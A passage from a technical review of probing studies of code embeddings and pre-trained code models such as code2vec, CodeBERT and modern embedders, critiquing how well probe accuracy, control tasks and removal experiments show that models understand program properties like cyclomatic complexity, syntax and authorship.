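A model that does worse without names isn't necessarily making a mistake. The method body `return a * b;` might compute the area of a room or the cost of an order. `return price * quantity;` does the same computation, but it is obviously the cost. Names are often the only evidence in the code of what a method is for, and since programmers usually choose them to be helpful, a model that ignored them would do worse on ordinary code. Shen and colleagues make this point themselves, adding that descriptive names help programmers find defects and that misleading cues can fool people too.

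In the summaries that Le and colleagues collected, the effect of removing names depended on the code. Without the names in a Minesweeper game, GPT-4o no longer recognised the game and described the code line by line instead. Its average score for summaries of such classes fell from 87 to 59 out of 100, but only from 73 to 70 for solutions to programming contests, where variables tend to have names like `n` anyway. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the summaries against references that describe the original code. A summary that correctly explains how numbers change in a grid, but doesn't mention Minesweeper, would therefore get a low score even if the model had missed nothing that was still in the code.

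Shen and colleagues asked models to identify the types of 317 Python variables, which could all be worked out from the surrounding code, and replaced only the name of the variable being tested. GPT-4o-mini identified 82.6% of the types with the original name, 79.5% with a placeholder and 84.9% with a name suggesting the wrong type. Neither replacement made a statistically significant difference for GPT-4o-mini or the other two models. These were easy cases, but they show that the models don't follow names in every task.

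Whether an embedding should ignore renaming therefore depends on the property. If an edit *t* leaves a property unchanged and the remaining code still determines it, the classifier *g* should give the same answer for the vectors of both versions:

g(f(t(x))) = g(f(x))

Renaming variables does not change a program's cyclomatic complexity or behaviour, so a classifier for either property should make the same predictions after renaming. A method's purpose also stays the same, but renaming may remove the evidence for it, making some loss of accuracy unavoidable. An authorship classifier is supposed to recognise an author's choice of names, so its predictions can reasonably change.

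Code search and plagiarism detection also need to treat variable names differently, so no single distance between vectors can serve both. A developer who searches a codebase for "total of an invoice" wants a method that multiplies `price` by `quantity` to rank above one that multiplies `width` by `height`. A plagiarism checker should treat the two methods as identical, because renaming variables is the easiest way to disguise copied code.

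A classifier can pass the test even if renaming moves the vector a long way, because it can learn to ignore the directions of that movement. So the low similarity between the two factorial vectors would be a serious problem for a near-neighbour search, but it doesn't prove that a complexity classifier would fail. To find out, an experimenter would have to train the classifier on normal code, freeze it, and test it on edited copies. Nobody appears to have done this for complexity with code2vec, doc2vec or Saletta and Ferretti's ast2vec, although *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) uses edits to source code in a similar way to study the internal vectors of language models.

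## Probes of pre-trained code models

Code2vec computes one vector per method, while a transformer such as CodeBERT computes one for every token, or piece of a token, in each of its 12 layers and in the embedding layer before them. Each vector has 768 numbers, so CodeBERT represents the 47 tokens of `indexOf` with at least 47 × 13 × 768, or about 470,000, numbers.

Researchers test these vectors in the same way as older embeddings, with a frozen model *f* and a small trained classifier *g*, which they call a probe. They now also have to choose a layer, and they can test properties of single tokens as well as of whole programs. If hᵢ is the vector of token i in the chosen layer, a linear probe computes

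P(label) = softmax(A hᵢ + b)

and training fits only A and b. A probe with one hidden layer, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), computes

P(label) = softmax(W₂ max(0, W₁ hᵢ))

and can use combinations of numbers that a linear probe would miss. For a property of a whole program, experimenters often average the token vectors first.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can do well by memorising the vocabulary. The token `if` is always a keyword, so a probe only has to recognise `if` and remember the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The labels follow no rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Then

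selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose there are five equally common labels and 1,000 test tokens, 900 of which also occurred in training. A probe that memorises perfectly gets those 900 right on the control task, plus a fifth of the other 100 by chance, for 92%. If it scores 95% on the real task, its selectivity is 3 points. A weaker probe that scores 94% on the real task and 55% on the control task has a selectivity of 39 points, so its real-task score is better evidence about the vectors, even though it is lower.

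Hewitt and Liang found such a contrast when they predicted the parts of speech of English words from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely changed the real-task score, at 97.2%, but lowered the control score to 80.6%.

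Selectivity also depends on the vectors, which makes it harder to interpret. The second layer of ELMo gave slightly lower accuracy than the first but higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because it is harder to tell from that layer which word a vector belongs to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" a single label, although the real word can be a noun or a verb, so memorising is the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the study's other results suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still standard despite these problems, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) presents them as the baseline for probe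 accuracy.

Control tasks are of little use for whole-program properties such as cyclomatic complexity. Hardly any test program also occurs in the training data, so a probe can't get a high control score by memorising random labels, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. For such properties, it is more useful to compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on a simple feature, such as length, and one trained on the embeddings of a network with random weights.

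### Early probes of code models

Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, trained linear probes on four models, including the original BERT, which was trained on English text. For each task, they used 10,000 Java samples divided equally among the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Length (5 classes) | Type of syntax-tree node (20) | Complexity (10) | Misspelled type name (2) |
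|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT (English) | 76.1 | 89.9 | 42.7 | 86.9 |
| CodeBERT | 68.2 | 89.5 | 41.4 | 93.9 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.4 | 92.6 | 40.8 | 90.1 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.1 | 85.5 | 46.7 | 97.2 |

BERT comes first on length and second on node types and complexity. Karmakar and Robbes suspect that the code models encode these properties less well than expected. It seems at least as likely that the tasks need little knowledge of code, since length is a count of tokens and complexity is nearly a count of certain keywords. The last task was meant to test semantics, but its negative examples contain primitive types with two letters swapped, such as `itn` for `int`, so it tests spelling more than semantics.

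The complexity scores look worse than they are because an estimate that is off by one class counts as fully wrong. If a probe's estimates were normally distributed around the true complexity with a standard deviation of 1, it would pick the right one of ten classes only about 44% of the time. So the models may encode complexity fairly well. But the same vectors also predict length well, so the probe could be relying on length, and Karmakar and Robbes used neither a length baseline nor a control task.

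In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) chose much better baselines. They used linear probes to test BERT and several code models, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART, on eight tasks. For the depth of the syntax tree, the baseline was a regression on the number of tokens, which is the length baseline that the complexity tests lack. For a token's position in the tree, the baseline predicted that token's most common position, so a probe that had only memorised the vocabulary would not beat it. They didn't use control tasks, but these baselines serve much of the same purpose.

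Every model beat the baseline on all eight tasks. The vectors held information about the code, including tree depth, whether a variable is still in scope, and which variable a value comes from. GraphCodeBERT did best on that last task, as expected, since its training included predicting such links. The middle layers usually gave the best results. Hiding punctuation lowered scores on almost every task, while renaming identifiers affected only the prediction of variable names.

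On two tasks, the models barely beat a classifier that counts words. The first was distinguishing readable from unreadable code, with only 200 examples. The second was telling 550 correct solutions to one programming problem from 384 wrong ones. Correct and wrong solutions often look almost the same, so the second task is the closest of the eight to a test of behaviour. BERT did about as well as the code models on both. Troshin and Chirkova conclude that the models encode basic properties of code but not the deeper aspects of its meaning. But with so few examples, a modest advantage for the code models could have gone undetected.

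### Recovering whole syntax trees

Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tried to rebuild the entire syntax tree from the token vectors. Their probe first projects each 768-number vector onto a smaller space, using a learned matrix B. The squared distance between two neighbouring tokens in that space,

dᵢ = ‖B hᵢ₋₁ − B hᵢ‖²,

should be large where the tree branches near its root and small where it branches near its leaves. Take the condition `i < n && found`. After a step that turns the tree into one with two branches at every node, the heights at which neighbouring tokens meet are 2, 1, 3 and 1. The largest value lies between `n` and `&&`, so the probe splits the expression there, into `i < n` and `&& found`. It then splits each part at its own largest value until only single tokens remain. Only the order of the distances matters. The probe gets the type of each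 node from the same space, by comparing vectors with one learned vector per type.

The probe was trained on 20,000 functions in each of three languages. A node counts as recovered only if its type and its first and last tokens are all correct.

| Model (best layer) | Python (F1) | JavaScript (F1) | Go (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's embedding layer | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
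| RoBERTa (English) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The baselines with random layers and with no layers show that the probe doesn't simply learn to parse by itself, so the lack of a control task matters less here. But a model trained on English text achieves more than four fifths of GraphCodeBERT's gain over the baselines in all three languages. Most of what the probe uses must therefore come from a general ability to group neighbouring tokens, and training on code adds less.

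The best layers were again in the middle, and the probe worked best when its space had 64 to 128 dimensions. Hernández López and colleagues infer that the models store syntax compactly. That is plausible, but the probe does worse in larger spaces partly because of its design. Training pushes B to preserve distances within its space, so at 768 dimensions B can only rotate the vectors, which leaves the distances between tokens unchanged.

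These results aren't directly comparable with those of Paaßen and colleagues, whose ast2vec rebuilds a beginner's program from a single vector of 256 numbers. AST-Probe receives one vector per token, so its input already gives the number and order of the tree's leaves.

*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended the test from syntax to dependencies between statements. In `indexOf`, `return i` has a control dependency on the condition `a[i] == x`, because it runs only if that condition is true. It has a data dependency on `i++`, which changes the value it returns. The probe receives the vectors of two pieces of code and predicts whether such a dependency exists between them. Ma and colleagues tested CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5, and added StarCoder, CodeLlama and CodeT5+ in a later revision.

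Scores exceeded 0.7 on Matthews correlation for pairs of nodes in the same small part of the syntax tree. Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, and 0.7 corresponds to about 85% accuracy when classes are balanced and error rates are equal. The four smaller models did best in layers 2 to 4. Scores for dependencies were lower and varied more, and CodeT5 and CodeBERT scored highest on them. Control flow was the hardest to recover. The larger language models had no great advantage.

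Ma and colleagues' probe was an MLP preceded by a trainable attention layer. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that flexible probes like this can learn much of a task on their own, and Ma and colleagues ran no control task to check for this. They did also probe the embedding layer, so the differences between layers are more informative than the scores themselves.

### Small sets of neurons

Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023) applied control tasks to code models in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*. They trained a linear probe to label Java tokens, and it was 99% accurate on CodeBERT's vectors. It still scored 77% on random labels, because tokens such as `=` recur often and always have the same label. They then removed such tokens and kept six classes, including identifiers, keywords, types and numbers. Accuracy fell to 86% on the real labels and to 15% on random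 labels, which is about chance level.

A selectivity of 71 points rules out memorising single tokens, but the probe could still be using their spelling. In the real task, `79` and `104` are both labelled as numbers, which the probe could learn from their digits. Their labels in the control task are unrelated, so spelling wouldn't help there.

Sharma and colleagues then tested how many neurons the probes need. CodeBERT and the six other models they studied each have 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons, counting the embedding layer. They trained a probe on all of a model's neurons, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in that probe, and trained a new probe on the top few. They also tried dropping whole layers and near-identical neurons.

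| Task | Model | Score with all 9,984 neurons | Score with fewer neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling tokens (accuracy) | CodeBERT | 88.6% | 90.1% with 299 |
| Labelling tokens (accuracy) | GraphCodeBERT | 88.4% | 88.5% with 209 |
| Finding defects (accuracy) | CodeBERT | 64.0% | 64.2% with 79 |
| Finding clones (F1) | GraphCodeBERT | 0.805 | 0.809 with 9 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that over 95% of the neurons are redundant for these tasks. Several different subsets worked about equally well, so the neurons left out of any one subset may still carry the information. The results on defects and clones are weak evidence about pre-training, because they first trained the models further on each of those tasks. That training may have concentrated the relevant information in a handful of neurons. For token labelling, they did no such further training, and the probes needed dozens to hundreds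 of neurons.

Saletta and Ferretti tested single neurons of a separate autoencoder, whereas Sharma and colleagues combined many neurons of the code model itself, with positive and negative weights, so they could also find properties spread over many neurons. They scored the combination on separate test data.

Some neurons are easy to interpret. The five tokens that most activate one neuron in the fifth layer of CodeGPT-Python are all numbers (79, 104, 78, 118 and 99). Other neurons respond to more than one type of token. One neuron in CodeBERT takes negative values on identifiers and positive values on numbers. Saletta and Ferretti's rule counts only high activations, so it would associate this neuron with numbers but not with identifiers.

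### Does predicting complexity take deep analysis?

Probing studies still usually use cyclomatic complexity as their structural property. *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (2023) uses it to test how well a model's vectors capture structure, and *LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide how many layers of a model to remove.

They want to train a language model to recognise types of security weakness in C and C++ code, and a smaller model would take less computation to train and run. To get one, they train a probe on every layer of BERT-large and of Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, to predict two code metrics, complexity and Halstead difficulty. They keep the layers up to the point where the probes do best and discard the rest, which removes 8 of BERT's 24 layers and 13 of Gemma's 18 with little or no loss in detecting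 weaknesses.

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues justify their choice of metrics by saying that, unlike line counts, these metrics are hard to predict, "requiring the LLMs to deeply understand and analyze the code". That is almost certainly wrong for complexity, because nearly every decision that adds to it has its own keyword or operator, such as `if`, `for`, `while`, `case` or `&&`. A text search that skips comments and strings can therefore approximate it without parsing the code.

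Complexity can still be hard to predict from a model's vectors because averaging them gives the proportion of decision keywords, not their number. Suppose one direction in the vector space has the value 1 for decision keywords and 0 for all other tokens. If *k* of a program's *n* tokens are decisions, the average vector has the value *k/n* in that direction. For `indexOf` this is 2/47. A method with 94 tokens and four decisions has the same value, although its complexity is 5. Recovering *k* requires multiplying this value by *n*, which a linear probe can't do exactly. Code2vec's averaging has the same weakness.

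The design also makes the task easier than it sounds. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used only complexities from 1 to 5 and removed programs longer than 512 tokens for BERT and 1,024 for Gemma. They call their probes linear but built them as MLPs. They report how far each model's detection score exceeds its probe accuracy, and those gaps imply an accuracy on complexity of roughly 46% for BERT and 58% for Gemma. Both are well above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common classes. But the study has no baseline for length, which tracks complexity closely, or for keyword counts, so these figures don't show that the models analyse structure.

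If predicting complexity required deep analysis, the later layers should predict it best. In BERT, the best layer was around the fifteenth of 24, but in Gemma, the probes were about at their best by the fifth of 18. Keyword counting could explain Gemma's early peak.

The method can still be useful for shrinking models. Removing random layers did more damage, especially in Gemma, and so did removing two or more further layers from the top. But Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues didn't repeat the procedure with a probe for the number of lines, which might have led to the same choice of layers.

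### Function and style in 14 embedding models

In *Lost in the Latent Space*, the most extensive recent test, Sun and colleagues examined whether one vector can represent both what a program does and how its author wrote it. They studied 14 models that produce one vector per program. Four are built for code (UniXcoder, Voyage-Code-3, CodeR and Jina-Code-1.5B), and ten are general text embedders, including OpenAI's Ada-002 and two text-embedding-3 models (TE3).

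The test of function used 3,712 programming-contest problems, each with one solution in C++, one in Java and one in Python. A probe had to predict which of 37 algorithm tags belonged to each solution. Its score was the average of the F1 for each program. If the true tags are "greedy" and "math" and the probe answers "greedy" and "sorting", the F1 is 0.5. All three solutions to a problem were in the same set, either training or test, so the probe couldn't just recognise a problem from training.

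The style probe classified contest programs by author, with 50 candidate authors per language. All probes had one hidden layer, and the scores are averages over five training runs.

Sun and colleagues also tested the vectors without any training. For each solution, they found the ten nearest solutions in the other two languages and counted a success if at least one solved the same problem. For each contest program, they found the ten nearest programs in the same language, this time counting a success if at least one had the same author. The probe scores in the table are averages over the three languages.

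| Model | Year | Algorithm tags (probe F1) | Author (probe F1) | Same problem in nearest ten | Same author in nearest ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 2025 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 99.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 99.1% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 99.0% | 33.2% |
| Voyage-Code-3 | 2024 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 98.5% | 47.1% |
| Jina-Code-1.5B | 2025 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 98.5% | 33.8% |
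| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 94.2% | 41.3% |
| Doubao-Large | 2024 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 86.5% | 60.1% |
| Ada-002 | 2022 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 50.4% | 93.3% |
| TE3-Large | 2024 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| BGE-M3 | 2024 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 18.4% | 95.7% |
| TE3-Small | 2024 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 17.6% | 95.2% |
| E5-Base | 2022 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 14.7% | 93.5% |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 2025 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 14.2% | 97.3% |
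| UniXcoder | 2022 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 12.6% | 88.8% |

Authorship is clearly recoverable from every model. The lowest average score is 0.48, while guessing among 50 authors would be right 2% of the time. Some of this performance may come from copied text, since contestants often start every program from the same personal template. Sun and colleagues removed repeated submissions for the same task but don't mention removing templates.

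The evidence on function is harder to judge because Sun and colleagues report no baseline for the tags and ran no control task. A probe that gave every program the two or three most common tags would get some right, and one that counted words might do better. The differences between models are still informative, because the task and the kind of probe were the same for all of them.

Sun and colleagues found that models that scored higher on tags tended to score lower on authorship, with a correlation of −0.473. They take this as strong evidence that "optimization for one property inherently compromises the other". The probe results don't support so strong a claim. Even if the 14 models were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time, and several of them are closely related. Doubao-Large has the highest average on tags and still reaches 0.92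 on authorship, so a single vector can keep both kinds of information.

### Which property governs distance

Without a probe, the trade-off is much stronger. The correlation between finding programs that solve the same problem and finding programs by the same author is −0.932, too strong to be due to chance. In six of the models, function largely determines which programs are close together. In another seven, style matters more, though Ada-002 and TE3-Large still find a program that solves the same problem half the time. Doubao-Large falls between the two groups.

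Probes recover tags about equally well from Llama-Embed-8B and Qwen3-0.6B vectors (both score about 0.45), but Qwen3-0.6B finds the same problem 94% of the time and Llama-Embed-8B only 14%. The two models' vectors contain similar amounts of information about the algorithm, but distances between Llama-Embed-8B vectors depend more on other differences between programs. The same was true of security weaknesses in Saletta's ast2vec vectors.

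Training data and objectives are likelier than age or size to explain why some models give more weight to function. Llama-Embed-8B and Qwen3-8B both date from 2025 and have about eight billion parameters, but they are near opposite ends of the table. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were better at finding code that solves the same problem and worse at finding code by the same author, though nearly all of the change came between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

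Chance performance differs greatly between the two retrieval columns. Ten random picks would include a solution to the same problem about 0.3% of the time, because only two of the 7,424 candidates qualify. They would include a program by the same author about 18% of the time, because each author wrote roughly 2% of the candidates. Qwen3-8B's 32% on same-author retrieval is therefore not far above chance, whereas UniXcoder's 13% on same-problem retrieval is far above it.

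The search for solutions to the same problem also requires matching programs across languages, while the search for programs by the same author stays within one language. A model might group Python solutions to a problem but fail to connect them with C++ solutions. Some of the apparent conflict between function and style could therefore be a conflict between function and programming language. Searching for solutions to the same problem within one language would separate these explanations. Sun and colleagues also can't rule out that some models were trained on these public programs.

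### How far harmless edits move a vector

In a final experiment, Sun and colleagues rewrote 100 short programs in each language without changing what they do. They had GPT-5.4 produce the edits, kept only versions that passed 100 tests, had Claude Opus 4.5 check them, and inspected a fifth by hand. This left 4,500 pairs, with five kinds of edit at three strengths. They measured the shift as

shift = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity),

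so an unchanged vector has a shift of 0. The table gives the average shifts for some of the models under the strongest edits.

| Model | Loops and branches | Data and declarations | Names and layout | Division into functions | Added dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 7.3 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| Voyage-Code-3 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| Ada-002 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
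| E5-Base | 3.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 11.3 | 16.9 | 18.5 | 24.4 | 30.7 |
| UniXcoder | 16.7 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 37.1 | 45.3 |

In all 14 models, rewriting loops and branches moved the vector least. Sun and colleagues infer that the models abstract away from control flow, but the vector may move less because these edits change less text. Replacing `for` with `while` in `indexOf` leaves almost every token the same, while inserting dead code adds new tokens and often new names. They grouped the edits by the share of code blocks that changed, but a block counts as changed whether one token differs or all of them do.

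Sun and colleagues also report that the vectors of models good at finding programs that solve the same problem shift less on average. For edits that change how a program is divided into functions, the average shift is 5.5 for the good models and 11.5 for the poor ones. Individual models don't fit this pattern well. CodeR is the best at finding programs that solve the same problem, yet its vectors move more than twice as far as those of E5-Base, which is among the worst. Raw shifts aren't comparable between models, because a model that gives even unrelated programs a high similarity will show only small shifts. Dividing each shift by the model's average distance between unrelated programs would correct for this.

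All of the edits preserve behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether a model's embeddings reflect changes in behaviour. If changing `==` to `!=` in `indexOf` moved a vector less than a behaviour-preserving rewrite of the loop did, the small shifts under behaviour-preserving edits would show only that the texts were similar.

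## Whether decodable information is evidence of understanding

A classifier might use a model's vectors to predict some property of unseen programs with 95% accuracy, far better than any simple baseline. Concluding that the model understands the property requires three further assumptions, any of which could be false despite that accuracy: that the model, not the classifier, did most of the computation needed to predict the property, that the property affects the model's own output, and that it concerns what programs do as well as how they look.

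### What the source code already contains

An embedding can't contain more information about a program than the program's text does. In the notation of information theory,

I(P; f(X)) ≤ I(P; X)

where X is the source code, f(X) its embedding and P the property. I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If half of the methods in a sample are complex, there is one bit of uncertainty about each. The source code removes the whole bit, because anyone can compute the complexity from it, and the embedding can at best do the same.

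In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, as long as no two inputs produce identical vectors. That condition is almost certainly true, and if it is, we know the vectors contain this information before training any probe. The same argument applies to most networks with random weights, which nobody thinks understand anything.

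The assumption is less safe for embeddings with one vector per program. Paaßen and colleagues' ast2vec gives identical vectors to programs that differ only in the names they use, so no classifier can recover those names. But two methods of different complexity will rarely get the same vector from code2vec or doc2vec, so a flexible enough classifier with enough labelled examples could recover the complexity from either embedding. Code2vec's 62% in the single-neuron test therefore doesn't show that its vectors lack this information.

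### Ease of extraction

Embeddings differ in how easily a classifier can extract information from them. An encrypted copy of `indexOf` contains the same information as the original for anyone with the key, but a simple classifier couldn't predict anything useful from it.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reading, and one of their results illustrates it. They trained large probes to predict parts of speech from BERT's vectors and from those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they determine both the word and its context. But for Turkish, the estimate of that information was lower for BERT, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. The probe must have missed information in BERT's vectors, since it had only about 38,000 words to learn from.

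Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure the effort. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. With two classes, an untrained guess takes 1 bit per label. If the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after the first hundred methods, each further label takes only about 0.15 bits. The total is small when the probe learns the property from few examples. Voita and Titov also measured the total by having Alice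 send the probe's weights explicitly, and the results were similar.

They compared real part-of-speech labels with the random labels from Hewitt and Liang's control task, using ELMo vectors. The description lengths below come from the second method.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
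| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels have a far longer description length. In layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, while the description lengths differ by a factor of more than five.

Ease of extraction is a good reason to use an embedding. A developer with 300 labelled examples of a security flaw needs vectors from which a small model can learn quickly, even if a perfect classifier could learn the same thing from the text. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, concludes that probes with good controls support relative claims about how extractable a property is, but that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to make.

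This defence works poorly for cyclomatic complexity, because counting decision keywords in the source text already gives a good approximation without any training examples. If a classifier recovers complexity from an embedding 89% of the time after training on hundreds of labelled methods, the embedding has made the property harder to extract than it was in the source text. The defence is much stronger for a property that is hard to compute from the text, such as the value a loop returns.

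### Removing a property from the vectors

A property can be easy to extract from a model's vectors without affecting anything the model does. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a linguistic property had the same value throughout the training data, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still predict it from the model's vectors.

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers remove the property from the model's representations and check whether its predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to BERT.

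1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Delete from every vector the directions that the classifier relies on. For one direction u of length 1, the new vector is v′ = v − (v · u)u.
3. Train another classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's last step, which predicts words, and measure the loss of accuracy.

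Deleting any directions does some damage, so the experiment also tested deleting the same number at random. The table shows the results for six grammatical properties of English text. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and its accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random directions |
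|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues removed information about one property at a time from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing part-of-speech information clearly harmed its predictions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted nearly the whole vector, and deleting as many random directions was almost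 as harmful. The study found no correlation between probe accuracy and the loss from removal, but it tested only six properties, too few to rule one out.

Deleting a property can also remove other information. As *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) explains, the full test therefore also checks whether giving the model the true labels restores its performance. The labels restored it for all the properties except grammatical relations. *LEACE* (2023) repeated the part-of-speech test with a more precise method of deletion. The effect on BERT was mild up to layer 8 and greatest in layer 11, whereas linear probes find parts of speech best in earlier layers. The layer where a probe does best is evidently not always the layer where the model depends on the property most.

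Probes sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov cites a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's vectors, which improved the model's accuracy on tests of subject-verb agreement.

Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which models perform well. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) measured how well probes could recover the grammatical structure of English sentences from 32 language models, then tested whether each model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Probe accuracy explained at most about 5% of the variation between models on this test, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Even for the grammatical link that determined whether a sentence was grammatical, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases.

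Removal would be easy to test on code2vec. An experimenter could delete the directions in its vectors that predict complexity and measure how far the F1 for method names falls, compared with deleting random directions. There seems to be no published test of this kind. If the score fell, the next step would be to check whether deleting the directions that predict length had the same effect.

### Concept directions in a vulnerability detector

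The closest test on code is in *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?* (Ferretti and Saletta, 2022). It examines whole layers, extending the work on single neurons in *Towards the evolutionary assessment of neural transformers trained on source code* (Saletta and Ferretti, 2022). Ferretti and Saletta trained two copies of CuBERT on the Juliet programs, one to detect division by zero and one to detect excessively large memory allocations. They then looked for four concepts in the networks' activations: a cast to an integer, at least 12 square brackets, a cyclomatic complexity above 10, and taking and returning an array.

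The researchers fitted a linear classifier to the activations for each concept in each of the 24 layers. The concept's direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and a program's signed distance from that boundary measures how strongly the concept is present. Accuracy was about 91% for complexity in every layer, 80% to 90% for casts, and 50% for random labels.

The flat 91% is suspicious because it suggests the information was there from the start. Ferretti and Saletta joined the outputs for all 512 token positions into one vector of 524,288 numbers. If short methods leave the later positions empty, as is usual for such models, the classifier can simply detect where the code ends.

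They tested whether the network uses the concepts in two ways. First, they took 100 vulnerable methods that the network had classified correctly and counted how many were on the positive side of each concept's boundary.

| Concept | Memory allocation | Division by zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cast to an integer | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Square brackets | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Complexity | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Array in, array out | 0.26 | 0.15 |
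| Random labels | 0.49 | 0.51 |

These figures measure only how often each concept occurs in vulnerable code, though Ferretti and Saletta interpret them as the concept's influence on the network's decision. If every vulnerable Juliet program contained a cast, the score for casts would be 1.00 even if the network ignored them. Ferretti and Saletta adapted their method from TCAV, which measures how the network's output changes as the activations move in the concept's direction, but they left out that step.

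The second test did look at the output. It used an evolutionary algorithm to generate Java methods in which a concept was strongly or weakly present, selecting and recombining the methods furthest along the concept's direction over 12 generations. Each of the 16 experiments produced about 2,200 methods. The test then compared the detector's accuracy on the half with the strongest signal and the half with the weakest.

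The division-by-zero detector seemed unaffected by complexity, even though a classifier could read complexity from every layer and it had scored 0.82 in the first test. This is the clearest evidence in the code literature that a decodable property need not affect a model's decisions. The other three concepts made the detector more likely to label a method vulnerable, whether or not it was. The evidence is weakened by the evolved programs, which follow Java's grammar but are meaningless and may not compile. The detector did badly on them in general, and that alone can make a network seem unaffected by a concept.

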